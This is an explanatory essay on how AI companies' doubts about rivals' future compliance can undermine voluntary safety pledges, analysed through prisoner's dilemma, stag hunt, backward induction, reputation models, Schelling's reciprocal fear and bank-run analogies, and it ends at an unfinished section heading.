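# How doubts about future compliance undermine voluntary AI safety commitments

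## What AI safety pledges promise and why doubt about them matters

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have publicly promised to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. For the most part, no court or regulator can make them keep that promise. Suppose tests show that one company's new model crosses a danger threshold the company has published. Its main rival has made the same promise, but the company expects the rival to break it next year, once the rival's own model is ready. Releasing the new model now would make the company the first to break the promise, but if it holds the model back, it gives up a year of sales and perhaps its lead, and the rival may expose the public to a dangerous model anyway.

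AI companies have put both their safety promises and their worry about competitors in writing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A year later, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

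A competitor clause, such as OpenAI's, makes one company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's takes effect after a rival has released something, but the company in the example is acting on a forecast, before it has seen any release.

If the parties to a promise expect someone to break it later, they have less reason to keep it now, so their doubt can cause the breach they fear. It is not obvious whether this happens among AI companies, or happens often enough to matter, because pledges also fail for many other reasons.

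### Pledges, defection and credibility

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about future conduct that no law obliges the promiser to make. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that such promises carry no penalties and often come with no monitoring. A company can sign and then do only part of what it promised, or nothing.

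A company that breaks a pledge may still face consequences. The policy writer Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that backsliding can bring public anger and government action. Courts also often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so a practice that began as a pledge can become the standard for everyone.

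Some pledges later gain legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each developer still sets the thresholds in its own framework, so the law makes the company's commitments binding without specifying how strict they must be.

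Defection means breaking or leaving a commitment to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Because this definition depends on motive, defection can be hard to identify. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes in public. Loosening a threshold is defection if a company does it to get ahead of a rival, but not if it does so because new tests show a smaller danger than it feared, and the revised document could be word for word the same in both cases.

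A commitment is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it because, when the time comes, doing so will still be in the promiser's interest or will depend on nobody else. A promise to publish test results is fairly easy to believe, since it requires little sacrifice and depends on nobody else. A promise to shelve a finished model that could earn billions is much harder to believe, even if the people who made it are sincere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies "cannot credibly promise" to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even when they want to, because shareholders may press them to cut corners. That is probably too strong, since reputation or the threat of a rival's response might also make a promise worth keeping, as enforcement does. How far they can do so is an empirical question.

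### Three levels of promise

When a company makes a safety promise by itself, it usually does so in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. In December 2025, METR found twelve such frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. A company can change its framework without anyone else's agreement. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the framework of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, beginning in September 2023. Outsiders may therefore doubt that the next version of a framework will keep the commitments that are burdensome to the company.

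A joint industry pledge is a promise that several companies make together, usually with a government as host and witness. Each signatory therefore has to consider what the others will do. The Seoul signatories included OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, companies that answer to different governments and know little about one another's unreleased work.

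Governments also make promises to each other. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Others may suspect that a government will sign and secretly carry on as before, but it could also lose office and its successor could drop the commitment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a domestic example from the United States, where a 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. That oversight disappeared when the administration changed.

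The main pledges, in order of date, are these:

- July 2023: seven companies make eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness; by Wang and colleagues' account, eight more companies join that September and Apple in July 2024.
- September 2023 onwards: companies begin to publish safety frameworks, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the first.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; METR counts four more by December 2025.
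- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls and audits, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Company and government commitments depend on each other. The Seoul pledge was largely a promise by companies to publish their frameworks, and under its terms company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. A company that expects governments to break their commitments therefore has one more reason to doubt that its competitors will keep theirs.

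### Two games

Game theorists have two simple models for this kind of problem, and doubt has quite different effects in each. In each table below, a company and its rival decide whether to hold back or release a dangerous model. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is the rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate.

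| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 points by releasing and 3 by holding back. If the rival releases, the company gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is better by one point either way, so in a single round the company would release even if it trusted its rival completely.

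Doubt about a rival's future compliance starts to matter when the two companies will compete again. A company may hold back today because it expects its rival to answer restraint with restraint next year, and a release with a release. Once it is sure the rival will release next year regardless, it no longer has that reason to give up the gain from releasing now. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest that very rapid AI progress would also weaken the incentive to cooperate, by making the contest more like a single round than a repeated one.

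The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. This table differs from the first only in the payoff for releasing alone, which drops from 4 to 2. The company might value releasing alone less because an accident would ruin it along with everyone else.

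| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company releases | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company now wants to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, since 3 is more than 2, and to release if it expects the rival to release, since 1 is more than 0. With these numbers, it holds back only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Doubt alone can therefore cause a breach. Two companies that would both rather hold back can each release because they fear the other will, which makes both fears correct. This is a self-fulfilling collapse, a breakdown caused by the expectation of breakdown among parties who would have cooperated if they had trusted one another.

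Believable reassurance is enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs or make future consequences matter more to the players.

Wildeford calls AI companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because a company that ignores safety while others maintain it moves faster, spends less and may capture the market. Askell and colleagues are less definite about which game the companies are playing. They take an older definition of a collective action problem, in which defecting is the better choice "regardless of what others do", and replace that phrase with "given what we expect others will do" so that the definition also covers the stag hunt.

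They also name five factors that favour cooperation. Four correspond to payoffs in the tables: a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever defects alone, and a large shared loss when everyone defects. The fifth is trust, which is not in the tables because it is a belief about what the other player will do. The argument about doubt concerns trust, and its strength depends on the four payoffs.

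The danger of the technology affects those payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed pace. If capabilities outrun safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own). When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leading firm pauses at some point to let safety catch up. In the middle range both patterns are possible, and the firms' expectations of each other can matter most. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may, for that reason alone, disagree about which of these situations the companies are in.

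### Other reasons why a pledge might fail

Doubt explains a broken pledge only if the company would have been willing to keep it had it trusted other companies to keep theirs. This is hard to check because it concerns something that did not happen, and there are at least five competing explanations.

One problem is vague wording, because what looks like a breach may be a disagreement about what the company promised. Wang and colleagues found the 2023 White House commitments too loose to score as written and had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The scope also changed. In July 2023 the commitments covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, but by September they covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that only the September wording covered. Wang and colleagues also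 gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public evidence, although the companies had mostly not promised to publish any, so the average score of 53% doesn't distinguish broken promises from a lack of disclosure.

A company may also break a pledge because keeping it costs more than the company expected. Testing takes money, and delay can forfeit the advantage of being first. If the company would release its model even with a firm guarantee that its rivals would hold back, now and later, then doubt about their compliance did not cause the breach.

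Companies also change their beliefs about risk. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, out of its Preparedness Framework and into other policies. It said the framework would prioritize risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI may have reconsidered what the framework was for, or it may have wanted one less constraint; the announcement is consistent with both explanations.

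Political pressure can push a company to abandon a promise, or force out the official who was going to ask about it, but it is seldom the only pressure. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, according to Wildeford. The geopolitical reason sounds like politics, while competition could mean doubt about rivals or the rising cost of staying out of a market.

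Finally, some promises were never meant to be binding. Wildeford uses the term "safety washing" for commitments that companies make under public scrutiny and later quietly drop. Outsiders were right to doubt any pledge made for show, but their doubt did not undermine anything. The 2026 accord may be one of these pledges, though it is too recent to judge. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, described it as only "a start".

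### What kinds of evidence can help

Game theory can show whether the argument about doubt is coherent and which conditions it needs, but not whether real companies meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the effect of doubt, because an experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and change only what the players expect, or whether they know which round is the last. However, the players risk only small sums of money and, unlike companies, have no shareholders.

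Voluntary programmes in other industries provide years of results from real firms that faced real costs. Their weakness as evidence is that firms choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members before any promise took effect. Arms-control agreements are the closest match to AI safety pledges in stakes, and they have a long history of parties expecting each other to cheat. But there are few such agreements, and each has its own politics.

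The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence on the question, but also the hardest to interpret. The record begins only in 2023, and the reasoning behind most decisions is private. The most useful cases are those where a company wrote down in advance what it would do if its rivals defected, since a condition stated beforehand is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

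## Why an expected last round can undo cooperation from the start

The company in the opening example stops holding back because it expects its rival to do the same next year. In an extreme version of this reasoning from game theory, two players give up cooperating in the first round of a long game because each expects the other not to cooperate in the last. The logic is sound, but whether it applies to AI companies depends on whether their contest has anything like a last round and on how sure they are of each other's reasoning.

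### Ten rounds, worked backwards

Suppose two companies play a prisoner's dilemma ten times, say once a year, and both know that the tenth round is the last. Each wants the highest total over the ten rounds. The payoffs are a little harsher than before:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Company releases | 5, −2 | 1, 1 |

Theorists label each payoff with a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 points for releasing alone, and S is the −2 points for holding back alone. R is the 3 points each gets when both hold back, and P is the 1 point each gets when both release.

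Backward induction means working out the last round first, then each earlier round in turn. Round ten is like a game of one round, where releasing earns a company more points whatever its rival does, so both companies release. Both know this in round nine, so neither can hope that holding back will persuade its rival to do the same in round ten, and both release in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Each company ends up with 10 points, when both could have had 30.

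This is called unravelling. Cooperation in each round depended on cooperation in the next, so when the players expect none in the last round, cooperation fails in all the earlier ones too. Making the game longer doesn't help, since the same reasoning applies to a hundred rounds. A promise in round one to hold back for the whole decade doesn't help either, because companies that break it lose nothing they weren't going to lose anyway.

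### When nobody knows which round is last

Real rivals seldom know when their contest will end. The weight a company gives next year's payoffs compared with this year's, written δ (delta), accounts for this uncertainty. It is the company's patience multiplied by the continuation probability, the chance of another round in which today's conduct can be rewarded or punished. If a company values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the contest will go on, its δ is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

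Suppose each company threatens permanent retaliation: it holds back until the other releases, and from then on it releases every year. If both hold back for good, each expects R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A company that releases now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

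δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The company with a δ of 0.76 expects 12.5 points from holding back and about 8.2 from releasing, so it has a strong reason to keep its promise.

Now suppose that releasing alone would also give a company a decisive lead, which raises T from 5 to 9. The threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75, and the same company only just clears it. If its estimate of the yearly chance that the contest ends rose from 20% to 22%, it would release. At the old T it could have tolerated a chance of 47%. (With T at 9 the two companies could also gain by taking turns to release, but a decisive lead is hardly something to take turns with.)

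Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to release every year, both will release every year, however patient they are. The payoff S does not appear in the formula because the calculation assumes that each company is sure the other is holding back.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies the same inequality to developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Young sums their payoffs over infinitely many rounds, so the model doesn't allow for a winner who ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can race or pace themselves, also without a final round. It shows that if racing forever is a believable threat, it can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing. Secrecy weakens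 the threat because a firm whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment can build a lead before its rival sees any reason to retaliate. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if this delay exceeds a certain length.

Cooperation can unravel even when the end is uncertain. Suppose both companies put the chance of the contest continuing at 90% this year, 80% next year, then 70%, then 60%, and at 45% or less from the fifth year on. If we ignore patience, these figures are δ, and we can again set T to 5. Nobody knows when the contest will end, and it might last for decades. But from year five δ stays below 0.5, the minimum for cooperation, so both companies release from then on. In year four δ is still 0.6, but the formula applies only if restraint now can earn restraint in the next round. Both companies know that they will release in year five whatever they do in year four, so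 they release in year four too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, back to this one.

Cooperation unravels this way only if both companies are sure of some date by which δ will have dropped for good. If the drop might come in any year, or never, that possibility only lowers δ today, and cooperation can survive as long as δ stays above the threshold. If δ might recover later, backward induction has no last round of cooperation to start from.

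### Would powerful AI end the contest?

Many people expect the AI contest to have a last round, in which the first company to build very powerful AI, perhaps AI that can improve itself, pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch or punish it. If they are right, the approach of such a system weakens a pledge by lowering δ, because there may be no later round that matters, and by raising T, because being ahead at that moment is worth so much.

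Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race with only this last round. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The "enmity", e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

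When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting its safety level s by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time with n equally placed teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

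With μ at 1.5 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams run a 25% risk of disaster and five teams run a 70% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams at maximum enmity, it rises from 25% to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to about 52% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This conflicts with the result on secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, while these teams choose once and then the race is over.

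*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a final round and derives how dangerous it would be, but doesn't show that AI development has one. A final round also doesn't always produce recklessness. In the paper's model, teams choose total safety when skill matters enough or when losing to another team is bearable.

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let the value of winning vary. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and has much the same effect as enmity. If W is near zero, racers have little reason to take a risk to win. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which players earn between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round and whoever leads at the end gets a prize of 100, which is more than a player could earn in forty rounds.

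*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players deciding when to enter a race. Its "suicide region" is a range of values for the technology in which both players race even though the prize has negative value after accounting for the risk. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that this happens because a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower can do nothing to reduce the danger.

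Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the most explicit treatment of how final the end of the race might be. Three companies race through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. At the end, one company wins a commercial prize. A single number sets how much finishing early improves a company's odds, ranging from a lottery to a nearly certain win for whichever company finishes first. In Gan's baseline, a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

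| How much early arrival helps | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are not a forecast, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and chose the baseline sensitivity so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The direction of the result is still informative. Self-interested companies go more slowly when less depends on the finish. Gan adds that a voluntary pledge to keep to a slow common pace would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up. That conclusion depends on the simplifying assumption that each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period.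 Companies in the model therefore cannot speed up later to punish a rival, and such retaliation could sustain a pledge.

### The case that there is no last round

A company that reaches very powerful AI first may not keep its lead. Employees take what they know to new jobs, and rivals can study released models and published research. Gan allows for customers who switch to a later model, and works out what would happen if every company published its capability findings at once. No company could get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace that suits them jointly. Real publication is slower and less complete, but each leak or imitation moves the industry some way towards that outcome.

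Even a company with a durable lead might be punished for breaking a promise. It would still depend on customers, staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and governments that permit it to operate, and all of them could hold the broken promise against it. Wildeford points out that backsliding on ordinary pledges can provoke public anger and government action. A company that had just caused widespread alarm would be at greater risk of both.

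The best argument on the other side is that self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one. In Gan's baseline, a company going at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff period and only three more to finish, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway through when the leader finished. This follows from an assumption that AI makes research ten times as fast by the end. If something like that happened, the leader might have a few months to make itself very hard to dislodge. But it would have to use its AI to end its dependence on everyone else, and a high score on a capability index doesn't mean it has done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

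The strong form of the belief, that the contest is sure to end with the first arrival, therefore looks doubtful. If it is false, δ need not collapse and T is closer to 5 than to 9, so the prospect of later rounds can support pledges. Companies would still have to settle on cooperation, and they would still have the ordinary reasons to break a pledge.

However, a false belief can do the same harm as a true one, because companies act on the δ they expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that worry about a decisive advantage could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Even a weak belief can be enough. With T at 9 and patience at 95%, a company has reason to release once it puts the yearly chance of a decisive finish above about 21%. A company that doesn't believe in a decisive finish at all still has to consider whether its rivals do.

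### The chain-store paradox

Long before anyone applied backward induction to AI, economists had noticed that its conclusions could be hard to believe. Reinhard Selten gave the classic example in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there. If it opens, the chain can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and both earn 0.

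In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it will share the market. The nineteenth competitor knows that a price war in its own town could not deter the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor opens and the chain earns 40. Yet if the chain fought the first five competitors and deterred the other fifteen, it would earn 75. Selten accepted the logic but still expected well-informed players to ignore it. He concluded that people have limited rationality and make decisions at different levels, so they can understand the solution to a problem without acting on it.

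Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players still use backward induction but assign a probability to every later choice instead of treating it as certain. In the ten-round game, suppose a company expects its rival to hold back in round nine. If the company also holds back, it gives up 2 points. If this persuades the rival to hold back in round ten, the company gains 4 points by releasing then. It should therefore hold back in round nine if doing so raises the chance of the rival's restraint in round ten by at least 50 percentage points. An increase that large is unlikely in a last round, but earlier in the game a smaller one is enough because there are more rounds in which to make up the loss.

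### A small chance that a player is committed

Rosenthal's players can hold any opinion about each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the players fully rational and added one small doubt. One company thinks there is a probability p that its rival is committed to tit-for-tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the other company's last move. Otherwise the rival is an ordinary profit-seeker. Both companies know how many rounds there will be.

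If a profit-seeking rival releases when a tit-for-tat player would have held back, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. Everyone then knows that two ordinary players are in a game with a known end, so cooperation collapses, and the rival gets 5 points once and 1 point a round after that. If it imitates tit-for-tat instead, it can keep getting 3 points a round, which earns it more points overall when enough rounds are left.

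The doubtful company also has a reason to hold back. It can hold back until its rival first releases, then release for the rest of the game. Compared with a game in which both release throughout, the doubtful company loses at most 3 points in total by doing this. If the rival is committed, the doubtful company gains at least 2 points in every remaining round. If p is 5%, the expected gain exceeds the possible loss when more than 30 rounds remain.

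The two incentives support each other. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone releases has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. So in a long enough game, almost every round is cooperative, even if p is tiny and the rival is in fact an ordinary profit-seeker.

Cooperation still breaks down near the end. With two rounds left, the profit-seeking rival will release in both, since it knows the other company will release in the last one. For the doubtful company, holding back now and releasing in the last round earns 8 points against a committed rival and −1 against an ordinary one. Releasing in both rounds earns 6 points against a committed rival and 2 against an ordinary one. The doubtful company should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to be committed, and a 5% chance is far below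 that.

The proof also needs many rounds. With these payoffs and a p of 10%, it rules out releases only while more than 103 rounds remain, and then only in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. If each round is a major model release and there are four a year, 103 rounds take more than 25 years. The proof guarantees nothing for the ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, and give an example where the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds although it should occur only in the last one. Players in laboratory experiments often cooperate for a while in games far shorter than the proof requires.

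For AI pledges, this reply is encouraging about the early years but much less so about the later ones. A company could keep its promises for a decade because its rivals think it might be sincere, whether it is or not. But its good record would then be weak evidence of its sincerity, since in the model a committed company and an imitator behave identically until near the end. The end may also be the worst time for a breakdown, because in Gan's baseline three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff.

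Cooperation also depends on what the companies are unsure about. Kreps and colleagues tried a second version in which a player might prefer mutual restraint to releasing alone, as in the stag hunt. Both companies release in every round if only one company's preferences are in doubt. If each thinks the other may have such preferences, they may cooperate for many rounds or not at all. By this account, one company's reputation for caring about safety is not enough to produce cooperation if everyone is sure that its rival cares only about profit.

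### What the players must know about each other

The full unravelling argument requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on without end. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive when only the later steps in this chain fail. Suppose the rival is an ordinary profit-seeker and the other company knows it, but the rival isn't sure that the company knows. The rival keeps pretending to be committed to cooperation in case the company believes it. The company cooperates too, because it profits as long as the rival thinks it may be fooled. They cooperate until near the end, although neither is deceived.

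Unravelling also requires the length of the game to be common knowledge. Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in Repeated Games* that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough to allow cooperation, even if the players almost certainly know the exact number of rounds. In the model in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024), each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, and cooperation can survive even when the two deadlines are closely linked. AI companies disagree in public about when very powerful AI will arrive, and none can be certain what the others privately expect, so complete unravelling from a date that everyone can foresee is unlikely among them.

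Small doubts don't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms developing a dangerous technology, each of which can stop permanently. With perfect information, backward induction leads them to stop. Past a certain level of danger, a firm would rather stop than continue alone. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at that point, the other will see this and stop too, so neither continues past it.

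They then add the same kind of doubt that Kreps and colleagues used, but the rival may be one that will never stop instead of one committed to cooperating. Firms also learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If each firm thinks the other is too unlikely to be rational, then in every equilibrium both race until disaster strikes, even when both are rational. In one numerical example where the danger is very high, however, a firm that could detect a stop almost at once would risk stopping first even if it thought its rival only about 5% likely to be rational.

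In this model, stopping is permanent, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that their backward-induction result depends on that. A company that pauses under a voluntary pledge can start again at any time, so its rival has to judge both whether the pause is real and whether it will last.

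## How fear of defection can cause defection

A company that doubts a rival's pause may start racing even though it would rather the pause lasted. Suppose several companies have pledged to hold back their most dangerous models, and one defector is enough to ruin the arrangement for the rest. The payoffs to each company are again invented:

| | All the others hold back | At least one other races |
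|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

As in the earlier stag hunt, racing alone earns less than joint restraint. A company that holds back while another races earns nothing, because it loses its market and faces the danger anyway. This time, however, a 50 percent chance that others will hold back is not enough to make restraint worthwhile.

If the company estimates a probability p that all the others will hold back, then holding back earns it 4p on average, and racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

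With two companies, each has to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. With six, the number that signed the 2026 White House accord, each has to be two-thirds sure that all five others will. If the five decide independently and the company trusts them equally, it must put each one's chance of holding back at about 92%, the fifth root of 2/3. At 90% each, the chance that all five hold back is 59%. Holding back then earns about 2.4 points on average and racing about 2.6, so all six race, and each gets 2 points when it could have had 4. With twenty companies, the number that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, each would need to be 98% sure of every other. *The Stag Hunt* (2003) likewise describes cooperation as harder among many hunters than between two.

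The calculation is too pessimistic if the companies' choices are linked. If only a change in the law affecting all five could make them race, someone who is 90% confident that each will comply can be 90% confident that they all will. The calculation is also too pessimistic if some signatories are so far behind that the others could ignore their racing.

### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied a military version of this problem, asking whether fear of each other's fear could lead two rational players to attack. The book version (Schelling, 1980) describes a householder who meets an armed burglar. Either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of fear. Schelling pointed out that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint funds are in the same position. Companies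 that have signed a pledge face the same problem.

Schelling built a model to test whether a small initial risk of attack grows as each side's fear feeds the other's. He found that it didn't, although it seems natural that it should. He gave each player a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. Peace was worth 1 point, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim −0.5. As long as each player's chance of such an attack was below 50%, fear added nothing to it, because both could see that neither had a reason to strike first. If either player's chance was above 50%, both attacked for certain.

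The same jump occurs among the six companies. Suppose each has a 7% chance of racing for reasons of its own, such as a new owner or a shortage of cash. The chance that none of a company's five rivals does so is 70%, which is high enough for it to hold back. If the figure is 9%, the chance falls to 62%, which is too low, and all six race.

Schelling did find that fear builds up gradually when he gave the players imperfect warning systems. A country that thinks an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence, so it has more false alarms. Its enemy then has more reason to fear an attack and does the same. AI companies may well be in this position, since they learn about each other's unreleased work from rumours, job advertisements and chip purchases. A company that expects cheating is more likely to treat an ambiguous sign as proof.

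### Runs on a pledge

Bank runs work in a similar way. A bank lends money for years but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. Suppose 100 depositors have $100 each in a bank whose loans are sound but would fetch only $8,000 if it had to sell them today. If the depositors leave their money alone, the bank can pay them all as the loans are repaid. If they all ask for it at once, the first 80 get their full $100 and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who doesn't need cash and has no doubts about the loans should still withdraw if she expects the others to.

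*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria, one of which is a bank run. In the model, a run does real economic damage and is not just a symptom of other problems at the bank. A pledge could likewise collapse without any bad news about the companies that signed it.

Deposit insurance can prevent bank runs because it makes waiting safe whatever other depositors do. To protect a pledge in the same way, someone would have to compensate a company that held back alone, or be able to stop the company that raced. Companies should abandon a pledge more slowly than depositors empty a bank. A depositor can withdraw in minutes, while a company with no model ready needs months to train one, and its rivals can use that time to find out what is happening.

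### Doubts about other companies' doubts

If restraint and racing are both possible equilibria, it would help to know which one to expect. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains an approach that Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. In its example, two people each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing earns θ (theta) if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out earns 0. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both know it exactly, they may both invest or both stay out.

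Now suppose each investor sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. One whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's is below 0, so she expects to lose about half a point by investing and stays out too. That gives an investor with a slightly higher estimate a reason to stay out, and the same reasoning repeats up to an estimate of ½. An investor whose estimate is above 1 invests whatever the other does, and similar reasoning works down from there to ½. Each therefore invests only if her estimate is above ½, however accurate the estimates are. When θ is between 0 and ½, the two usually miss an investment that would have paid off for both.

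Morris and Shin show that the players can reach the same answer more simply by treating every possible share of cooperators among the others as equally likely. With two AI companies, each then sees a 1/2 chance that the other holds back. With six, each sees a 1/6 chance that all five others do. Both chances are below 2/3, so the companies race. For them to hold back instead, the danger would have to lower both racing payoffs by another half a point with two companies, or another 1.5 points with six.

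This result is bleak, but it assumes that the companies don't talk to each other and that their information is mostly private. Morris and Shin also show that public information can have an outsized effect, because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. If a chief executive says in a televised interview that the pledge won't last, each rival has to consider both whether the remark is true and how the other rivals will react to it.

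### How one exit can trigger the rest

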